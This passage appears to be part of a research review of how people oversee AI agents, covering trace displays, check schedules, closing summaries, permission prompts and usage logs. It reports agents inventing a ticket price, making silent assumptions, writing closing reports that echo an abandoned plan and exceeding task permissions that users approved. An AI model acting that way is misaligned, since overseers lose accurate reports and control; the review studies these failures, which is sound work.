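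For *WaitGPT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) first interviewed eight people who used ChatGPT to analyse data. Seven rarely opened the code while the model was writing it and did something else instead. WaitGPT turns the code into a diagram that grows as the program runs. Each box is an operation, such as filtering or joining tables, and the diagram shows how the number of rows changes. In the researchers' invented example, a lecturer notices that rows have disappeared after a join and tells the program to match students by ID.

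Twelve people then judged whether the code for ten tasks was correct, using the diagram for half the tasks and only the code for the rest. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Mistake in the code | Correct judgments with the diagram | With code only |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted values as text | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Left out a condition for grouping | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Left out a filter | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
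| Did not remove duplicates (two tasks) | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Combined values wrongly | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| No mistake (four tasks) | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

Across the six tasks with mistakes, people were right 24 times out of 36 with the diagram and 21 times without it. The whole difference came from the sorting mistake, which was easy to see once people opened the table behind the diagram. The diagram helped little when the program had left out an operation, probably because the missing operation had no box to inspect. Tasks took about 141 seconds on average with the diagram and 136 without.

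Yet 10 of the 12 participants felt more confident that the analysis was correct when they had the diagram, and they found the work less mentally demanding. Making checks easier is useful in itself, but the diagram raised confidence much more consistently than it raised accuracy.

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary chat, a "stepwise" tool and a "phasewise" tool. The stepwise tool worked on one subgoal at a time and showed its assumptions and code for each. The phasewise tool first showed its assumptions about the whole task, then a plan and then the code. Users could edit all of these parts in both tools.

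Eighteen experienced data analysts each completed two tasks with every tool. The researchers had chosen tasks that the AI always got wrong by itself. Participants felt more in control with the two new tools and found it easier to intervene, but completion times did not differ significantly. In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished while a mistake remained. This happened 13 times with the chat, 10 times with the phasewise tool and 8 times with the stepwise tool, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants also failed to complete four tasks with the stepwise tool and one with the chat.

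Some participants avoided editing early steps because the tool then regenerated everything after them. One participant lost a correction to a later step this way. Another wanted the tool to mark the parts that were no longer valid and leave them in place. These tools already saved the old version as a separate branch, as PISTA does. This protects the old work, but the user may still have to redo the later corrections on the new branch.

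In all three experiments, people preferred the tool that let them inspect and change parts of the work, but no experiment showed a clear improvement in results. Kazemitabaar and colleagues note that their participants reported feeling in control, and that future work should measure actual control. One way would be to use Wang and colleagues' steerability measure, which compares the changed run with the one the user wanted.

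### Sending new instructions to a running agent

Unlike PISTA, which controls when it stops, other systems let the user intervene at any time. This is more flexible but requires the user to notice that something is wrong.

*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes a research agent whose plan is a file that the user can edit during the run. The user can pause the agent, change the plan, code or data, run commands, and then let it continue. With this agent, the manager in the spreadsheet run could pause after step 3 and repair the customer list directly.

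*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a coding and general-purpose agent that accepts messages without pausing. The agent adds a new message to the conversation before the model's next step, but does not stop a tool call that is already running. If the manager writes "match on customer number" while the merge script is running, the script finishes first. The agent then has to repair a file that no longer contains customer 2210.

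*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) offers two ways to redirect an agent. A direct message interrupts the agent's current turn, whereas the agent reviews an edited task description only after the turn ends. If the whole spreadsheet job took place in a single turn, the agent would review the edit only after it had sent the email. Users can enter the same instruction either way, so they need to know when each takes effect.

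None of these three projects reports an experiment in which people redirected a running agent. Yang and Weng tested ResearStudio without human intervention on the GAIA benchmark, where it answered 71% of the validation questions correctly. Sen reports a score of 62.2% on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. Zhao and colleagues had eight people answer questions about finished runs. They also had a second model inspect an agent's work and send it corrections. With one small model as the agent, this raised the completion rate from 44% to 78%. Feedback can therefore help an agent finish, but the experiment didn't test whether a person would notice the problem and write the right message in time.

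### How often to pause

Participants in the formative study for PISTA found very small steps wordy and disruptive, but they found steps that combined too many operations hard to check. PISTA therefore stops when it changes data or a calculation, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It groups the smaller operations needed for that change into one step. Under this rule, the agent in the spreadsheet run would stop at steps 2, 3 and 5. If it grouped steps 2 and 3 as "clean the data", the manager might approve the new date formats without noticing the rule for matching customers.

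Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of stops as a mathematical problem. Rare stops interrupt the user less, but after a mistake the user has more steps to inspect and the agent has more work to redo. In a simplified version of their model, the user checks after every n steps, and each step is right with probability p. A check takes c seconds. If the first wrong step since the last check is step m, the user spends d seconds inspecting each step up to m, and the agent spends r seconds redoing each step from m to n. The expected extra time for each stretch of n steps is:

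c + Σ pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p)[md + (n − m + 1)r], summed from m = 1 to n

The table applies this formula to an invented eight-step job. It assumes that a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 seconds and redoing a step takes 20 seconds. It also assumes that steps done after a correction are always correct.

| When the user checks | Extra time if 87.5% of steps are right | Extra time if 98% are right |
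|---|---|---|
| After every step | 105 seconds | 84 seconds |
| After every two steps | 76 seconds | 46 seconds |
| After every four steps | 74 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Only at the end | 91 seconds | 27 seconds |

Checking every two or four steps is faster for the less accurate agent than checking every step or only at the end, while checking only at the end is fastest for the more accurate agent. The full model lets each step have its own accuracy and duration, and finds the best schedule by working backward from the last step.

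Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Average completion time fell 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds with checks during the run. The reduction was about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but late mistakes took 4.5% longer to deal with. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks.

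These savings probably overstate the benefit for a reliable agent, because six of the seven runs each participant supervised contained a planted mistake. In a run with no mistakes, every extra check only adds time. The experiment also had no group that checked every step, though one person in the earlier interviews said they would rather do the task themselves than check every action.

The model also assumes that a user who checks will recognise a wrong result. In the spreadsheet run, even stopping at step 3 would help only if the screen showed which column the agent had used for matching.

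A schedule of checks that only minimises time might let a very accurate agent send an email without asking, because sending takes only a moment, even though a mistaken email can do harm beyond the lost time. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. *Morae* (2025) proposes something similar after a study with blind and low-vision users, who wanted the agent to stop at some steps and carry on through routine ones. Each step would get a score for how much it needs a pause, and the agent would stop when the score passed a threshold suited to the user and the situation. Payments would have a lower threshold than scrolling.

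An agent could also show its decisions without stopping. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched their agents for mistakes, but watching felt like wasted time and the traces were hard to follow. They then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one, which reads the run and lists decisions that the user never specified. Sidecar cannot change the run, so the user has to move a suggestion into the main chat.

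In an experiment with 16 people, Sidecar helped participants notice gaps in their own instructions and stay with the task. It also increased their mental workload, especially when suggestions came too often or concerned steps too far ahead. A note that the agent was "matching customers by name" could be enough to prompt the manager to correct it. But the agent would keep working while the manager read the note, and might reach step 8 before the manager made the correction.

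## Experiments with users: finding errors in the record of a run

A note that the agent is "matching customers by name" helps a manager only if they are at the screen to read it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people tried the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI, and eight wanted to leave it running, do something else and review the work later. Anyone who works this way has to find any mistakes by reading the record of the run. A record of every action takes too long to read, but a short one may leave out the step that failed.

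### What people missed in a full trace

The 12 participants worked for a large technology company and already knew about agents. Magentic-UI showed them the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each person ran three tasks at the same time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then checked whether the person and the agent had together reached the right result. They graded leniently, accepting any default the agent had chosen unless the participant had asked for something else.

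| Task | Wrong results | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart received two |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetiser recipes |
| Compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family's four visits to an aquarium | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find |

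In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent made up the child's price. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three people who saw this disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Two participants found this out, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. The agent seems to have made whichever assumption took less work. It treated the family as non-residents on the aquarium's website, where residents have to tick a box. A children's museum lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent assumed that the visitors were residents. Neither assumption would look like an error in a log.

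Nine participants found the record wordy, repetitive or hard to follow. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something there seemed unlikely. This saves effort but can miss errors such as an invented ticket price, which looks like a real one. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### How little a closing message covers

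Users can read the agent's own summary instead of the full record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the closing messages of coding agents with the logs of 5,851 sessions by developers at work. They split each message into claims and matched each claim to at most one action. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that saw only the message and tried to list the kinds of action behind it recovered about a fifth of the log. Coverage was much the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so users cannot treat a thin summary as a sign of a bad run.

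The published totals work out to about four claims per message and 65 tool calls per session. "I ran the tests" counts as one action even if the agent ran them ten times. A useful summary of 65 actions has to omit most of them, but the agent decides which ones to omit, and it may not know which step went wrong. "I cleaned the data and emailed the totals" is a fair description of the spreadsheet run, but it leaves out the rule for matching customers.

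Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further the agent strayed from its stated plan, the more closely its closing message resembled that plan compared with the log. A reader who checks the summary against the plan could therefore find that they agree even though the agent did something else. The comparison was coarse because it used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing. The researchers also tried to measure how often the messages were false, but gave up because the model they used as a judge was too lenient. It had accepted 37 of 63 claims that a human reader rejected.

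### Three shorter records

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter records and made them by hand from finished runs:

- A flowchart shows the agent's main actions and their order.
- A citation summary explains the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots that support it.
- A specification lists the requirements that the answer must meet, with a tick beside each one met, and the assumptions the agent made. One such assumption was that the buyer of a museum membership would bring no guests.

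Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these records to judge whether the agent's answers were right, and they always had access to the full trace as well. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| Record | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
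|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation summary | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Each design came with its own three tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain part of this ranking. The participants' reasons are more informative than the ranking. Six said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can correctly show that the agent opened the right website and looked up a price even when the agent read the wrong line, and a flowchart of the eight steps in the spreadsheet run would also look very reassuring.

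Because the specification left out the process, participants found it hard to connect to what the agent had done. They went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary. The full trace ranked last of all the options for overall preference, but participants who also ranked the options for checking an answer put it first.

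### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The final design linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

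Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. Dividing the unrounded gap of 41.2 seconds by the typical spread of about 61.7 seconds gives 0.67. The correction reduces this to 0.65, which is written as −0.65 because the time fell.

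The researchers used a convention in which 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the times follow a bell curve, a g of −0.65 means that in about 68% of random pairings of a time from each interface, the time with the new interface would be shorter, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
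| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence in all judgements (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct judgements were both on right answers, which two people had wrongly rejected when using the ordinary trace.

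More worryingly, people using the new interface were no more confident in the right answers they accepted than in the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged 4.71 when the answer was right and 4.82 when it was wrong. With the ordinary trace, the averages were 5.05 and 3.64, so people's doubts were a useful sign of error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks caused the change. The researchers had ticked a requirement whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if the agent had not met it. An automatic system relying on the trace might do the same.

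Twelve people are enough to reveal a serious problem, such as ten failures in twelve attempts at the aquarium task, but too few to measure a modest improvement. The study can't establish whether the interface helps people find errors, because the interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized decline to a large gain. The interval for the time saving includes zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors barely excludes zero, and that comparison was one of many and used just 11 missed errors with each interface.

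Many participants also worked out the answer themselves in a browser, which may have evened out the results. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, where people may do worse than 13 out of 24. Nine of the 12 checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, but people who did this could still miss an error elsewhere in the run.

### A plan placed before the working

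Many traces begin with the plan, and readers seem to like this. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether seeing the plan first helps readers find mistakes in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* Fifty people read solutions, averaging about four steps, to short problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning. The model used no tools and changed nothing outside its answer, so these were not agent runs, but using short problems allowed them to present the same question in six formats.

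GPT-5 wrote all the solutions, and the researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in every format. They then inserted one mistake into some of the solutions. The table shows three of the formats.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted mistakes located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution (plan-and-solve) | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
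| Subproblems solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

A false alarm means the reader reported an error in a correct solution. False alarms waste time and can lead people to damage good work, as some participants did when they edited correct plans before a run. The last column shows how often readers picked the step that contained the mistake, so it is closer to a measure of missed errors, where the reader accepts something wrong. Solutions divided into subproblems drew the most false alarms of the six formats, yet readers located nearly as many mistakes in them as in plain text. Plan-and-solve did badly on both measures.

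Each person looked for errors in each format only once, so the counts are small. The 19.2% is five false alarms in 26 correct solutions, and the 7.7% is probably two in 26. The preference vote was also close, at 13 to 11. The gap in locating mistakes is much wider, but Lim and colleagues report no statistical test for it, and the formats also differed in length and wording. The experiment gives reason to doubt that putting a plan first makes the work easier to check, but it can't show how large the effect would be in a run of 50 steps.

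### Where a better display did help

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) obtained a much better result with VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a tree of actions and marks the failed ones in red. They had first interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who doubted summaries written by agents and preferred evidence of what an agent had done. VibeTrace therefore builds its tree from recorded actions.

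Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real coding sessions. Some questions were about what the agent had done, and others were about where an error was or what had caused it. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with the tree and 76% with the ordinary log. They took 44 seconds per question with the tree, compared with 100 with the log. Both differences were statistically significant.

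The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the Magentic-UI experiment. Readers answering a multiple-choice question about an excerpt knew what to look for, chose from a list that included the right answer, and had little to search. The people judging Magentic-UI's answers had to decide whether anything was wrong.

A tree like VibeTrace's can quickly take a user from a visible symptom to its cause. In one user's own work, the agent had failed to produce a web page, and the tree showed three steps in red. The first was a harmless limit on web searches. The other two led to the cause, a missing tool for writing files. The tree would not have shown the merge at step 3 of the spreadsheet job in red, because the merge ran without an error.

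### Checks that could not reveal the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what people do when nothing looks wrong. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

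Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly lower when they missed a defect than when they fixed one.

People who missed an error had usually done some checking. In one task, a program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got toward such a test.

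| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The largest drop-off was between the first two stages, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five attempts, the participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not understand what it meant.

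People who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these defects and beginners 17%, but frequent use of agents made no measurable difference. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong, and their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of them recognised the defect, partly because their checks tended to be better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

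A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is tentative.

The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 8% of the hardest and 75% of the easiest. The tasks were also much smaller than ordinary software work, each with a full list of requirements and a single function to examine. A person reviewing a long run first has to work out which of its many steps to examine in this way.

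### Showing the options the agent did not take

A reader can easily check whether the agent used names or customer numbers, but only if they know it had to choose, and the plan may not help them notice that. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents worked for between less than half an hour and more than 19 hours. The participants' written plans set the overall task but left open which directions to pursue, which hypotheses came first and how to settle ambiguities. One participant confirmed that an agent had followed the plan and only later found an error in how it had carried out a step. Another discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000.

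One remedy is to show the alternatives beside the result. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 48 people who knew some statistics. Participants gave their opinion on a question, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, then saw an AI's analysis of real data and gave their opinion again. Experts had identified nine defensible ways to do each analysis, and the results conflicted. Each participant saw a single result for one question and, for another, a map of three or nine results that listed the choices behind each.

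The researchers measured reliance as the weight a person gave to the AI's result:

W = (b₁ − b₀) / (r − b₀)

Here b₀ is the person's estimate before seeing the result r, and b₁ is the estimate afterward. Someone who starts at 2, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 has a weight of 4/8, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it.

With the map, participants put about 0.28 less weight on extreme results, and their final opinions were closer to the middle of the nine results. They also spent over two minutes longer on the analysis and found it more mentally demanding. Increasing the number of results from three to nine had smaller additional effects. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 participants named a specific alternative model or variable, which suggests that people seldom think of untried options by themselves.

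The single result was always the highest or lowest of the nine, so the experiment probably overstates the danger of seeing only one typical result. It also measured reliance where no answer was uniquely correct, which is different from finding an error.

For the spreadsheet job, a map might show "match by name: 202 customers" beside "match by number: 203 customers", so the manager would not have to think of asking how the customers were matched. But in the experiment, experts had listed the options, and an agent that never noticed the customer numbers would not list matching by number. Producing the alternatives also takes extra computation.

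Atlas, which Suh and colleagues built after their interviews, displays a research agent's run as a tree of the paths the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on their own research questions, one in Atlas and one in a chat window with a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items.

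All 14 participants preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why, and 13 reported a lower workload with it. The ordinary log also contained the paths the agent had not taken, but participants had trouble finding them in the text. Workload fell with Atlas but rose with the path maps, perhaps because Atlas reorganised a long record that people already had to search, while the maps added material to a page that otherwise showed one result.

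Suh and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood a run, but not whether they found more errors. The Magentic-UI results are a reason not to assume that people who feel they understand a run better will also find more of its errors. Six participants went on using Atlas for about a week, and one of their cases is encouraging. The agent's summary had given a participant the impression that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had never managed to retrieve the data.

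## Evidence from deployed agents: usage records, interviews and incidents

Participants in most of the experiments knew they were there to supervise an agent or check its work, which may have made them more careful than usual. Records of everyday use show how often people step in when no researcher has asked them to, and what they do then, but the records seldom show whether the final result was right.

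### How people step in

For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people to work with CowPilot, an open-source agent that browses the web. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten tasks of their own choice. They could pause the agent, take some actions themselves and hand control back. On average, people took 1.6 of the 8.7 actions in each run of a set task, and 0.9 of the 7.0 actions in each run of a task they chose. The paper also reports a total of 1,476 human actions, about three times what these averages imply, so the amount of human work is uncertain.

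Guo and colleagues described each user by four numbers: how often the user stepped in, how late in the run they did so, how much of the work they did, and how often the agent got control back. A clustering program then sorted the 20 users into four groups.

| Group | How often they step in | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | – | The agent finishes the task |
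| Takeover | Seldom | Late | The user usually finishes the task |
| Hands-on | Often, with many actions | Fairly late | Control passes back and forth |
| Collaborative | At selected points | Earlier | The user returns control to the agent |

The researchers had told the program to find four groups, and the groups average only about five people each. The table therefore describes this sample and does not show that there are four kinds of user.

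People stepped in to correct mistakes, to free an agent that kept repeating itself, and to help with parts of a page that it could not operate, such as drop-down menus. Some stopped the agent early because a task had gone wrong before. People also stepped in over preferences they had not stated. For example, people who asked for toothpaste might not mention a brand until they saw what the agent was doing. A plan that read "find toothpaste and add it to the cart" would probably not have prompted them to name one.

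An agent that could predict when its user would intervene could pause at those points and otherwise carry on. Guo and colleagues trained models to make this prediction from the screen, the history and the agent's proposed action. They excluded the hands-off group, which had no interventions to predict. Their best model classified 85.3% of steps correctly, the same as a rule that never predicted an intervention, because users let most steps pass. The published scores imply that the model predicted 8 of the 37 interventions in the test and raised 8 false alarms. It scored 0.303 on a timing measure from 0 to 1, slightly above the 0.293 scored by a general-purpose model from 2025.

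Users liked an agent that asked for help only when a model predicted that they would intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated CowPilot. However, 12 of the 16 had never used CowPilot, and the new agent also asked for confirmation less often. Users might have been just as pleased if it had asked equally few questions at random points. The ratings also don't show whether the agent's results improved.

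### What kind of help gets a run moving again

*Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how a team used agents in nearly all of its tasks while building a language model for research work. The researchers collected 769 task records from 56 people and asked them to recall the most consequential difficulty in each task. The table shows what happened in the 588 cases with a recorded difficulty and response.

| How the work moved forward | Share |
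|---|---|
| A person added context or clarified the requirements | 35.2% |
| A person diagnosed the problem or changed the method | 34.7% |
| A person edited part of the work | 3.2% |
| A person arranged resources | 2.2% |
| A person took over | 0.7% |
| The agent recovered by itself | 23.0% |
| It did not | 1.0% |

People helped in 76.0% of cases, mostly by telling the agent something it did not know. The correction "match on customer number" would be this kind of help. Information is evidently not always enough, since a weak agent in the desktop tests by Hu and colleagues often failed even after a hint that named the affected data. The agents in this project were much stronger, and their users were AI researchers who could often diagnose a technical fault. The sales manager could easily tell the agent that there are two Harbor Supplies, but might not be able to work out why a script had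 failed.

These figures rely on users' memories. Each user named one difficulty per task, and people tend to remember problems that took up their time. Users also couldn't report errors that an agent fixed while nobody was watching. The 23.0% therefore probably understates how often agents recover from difficulties of all sizes. The survey doesn't show how often failures went unnoticed, because users couldn't report those either.

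Of 627 main outputs, 354 needed substantial revision, and the agent made the changes after human feedback in about three-quarters of those cases. The team rejected only 1.0% of outputs outright. But these records cover finished outputs, so a task that someone had restarted three times could look the same as one that succeeded on the first attempt.

The median number of agent actions per human message also rose, from 11.0 to 28.5 in four weeks among 22 participants. A person who gives each message the same attention as before can therefore give each action less than half as much.

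OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Each task would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed in 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

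A person may have helped the agent finish some of the remaining 54% of tasks, so they may not all have failed. An earlier OpenAI report, which *Atria Dawn* cites, found that among longer tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successful ones had involved at least one human intervention. That figure leaves out the failures, so it doesn't show how often an intervention rescued a run. An intervention might be anything from a one-line clarification to a new approach.

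### Interruptions and later corrections

Users seldom interrupt a coding agent while it is working. In data from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions or more.

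People interrupt more as they grant more freedom, which could mean that they have changed how they intervene, not that they supervise more closely. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one when the request appears. After switching the requests off, the user has to interrupt instead. The median turn lasted only 45 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt, although one turn in a thousand lasted more than 40 minutes.

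For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public software projects. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they pushed back in 45.7% by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure after it had finished. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

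These users were quite active, but they mostly reacted to finished work. A user who did this with the spreadsheet agent would see "Done" only after the email had gone out. Late corrections are usually easier in a software project, because developers can change the code before they release it.

Users can push back even when the agent has made no mistake. Baumann and colleagues had a language model classify each session by the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but corrects details. Users who changed the goal itself were much rarer, at 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. Users may also accept work that is wrong because they do not notice a silent failure.

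Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers another large set of sessions and separates decisions about what to do (planning) from decisions about how to do it (execution). A model read the transcripts and attributed each decision to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. Matching customers by name is an execution decision, so users could control most of the plan and still leave a choice like this to the agent.

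The SWE-chat users chose to install a tool that logs their sessions and to publish the logs. Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters, who may not resemble other users. They may also know more about coding agents than most people, and so notice more mistakes. Anthropic's data cover far more people but only its own product.

### Abandoned runs and restarts

Restarts are hard to see in session logs, because a user can close one session and give the same task to the agent in another. Anthropic's study of expertise comes closest to measuring them. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model rated how much each user seemed to know about the task and picked out sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user.

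| Outcome of troubled sessions | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly successful | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned | 19% | 5–7% |

The abandonment range also includes users rated between novice and intermediate. People who know a subject seem better able to help the agent recover from problems, which fits the finding in *Atria Dawn* that help mostly consists of information. However, the model rated expertise partly on how precise the user's directions were and on who corrected whom. A user could be rated less expert because the session was going badly, so the rating method may explain some of the difference.

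Anthropic also defined abandonment narrowly, counting a troubled session as abandoned only if it failed and the agent wrote no code. This would exclude a session in which the agent wrote 500 lines that the user discarded before starting again, but include a failed attempt to write a report, which may not have needed code. If a user gave up on one session and succeeded in the next, the data would show one failure and one success with no link between them.

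SWE-chat may be missing sessions that people abandoned before saving any code, because its logging tool links records to saved changes. A model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculated that this average would fall to 58.6 if missing sessions made up 20% of the total and all scored zero.

The researchers also read the 50 sessions with the lowest ratings. In one common pattern, the user interrupted the agent and ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. Some of these users may have started again in a new session, but the ratings would not show this.

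Neither study counts restarts, so neither can show whether starting again is the usual remedy. In the logs, users often correct an agent within the same conversation. Researchers could estimate restarts by looking for sessions that open soon after a failed one and repeat nearly the same request. They would also need to check whether the user had restored the files, because a new conversation that begins with the old changes still in place is only a partial restart.

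### How people decide what to permit

A request for permission gives the user a chance to stop an action before it takes effect. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people use that chance. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents reported | Share |
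|---|---|
| They interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| They check the result once the agent has finished | 52.3% |
| They set limits before the run | 50.5% |
| They let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim the requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| They approve requests by default | 20.6% |

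About three-quarters of people looked more closely when the agent asked to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. They might therefore look more closely at a request to run a script that edits a spreadsheet. But people were also more willing to approve requests that seemed to fit the task, and this one would seem to fit because the user had asked for clean data.

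Users under time pressure paid less attention to the agent's work. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, so they tested whether the generated code worked without reading any of it. Another said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. More than half still wanted a permanent record of what the agent had done, which can help someone trace a mistake later even if nobody reads it during the run.

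People may well describe themselves as more careful than they are. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers for the survey from professional contacts and online communities, and did not watch anyone work. They cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, but this doesn't prove that users approve without reading, since most requests may be harmless.

Yan provides more direct evidence from an experiment, also described by Salerno and colleagues, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When the agent did more than its task allowed, a person had usually approved the action explicitly. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked even less of this overreach than case-by-case decisions did. Asking for permission evidently lets people stop an action but doesn't ensure that they recognise which actions they should stop.

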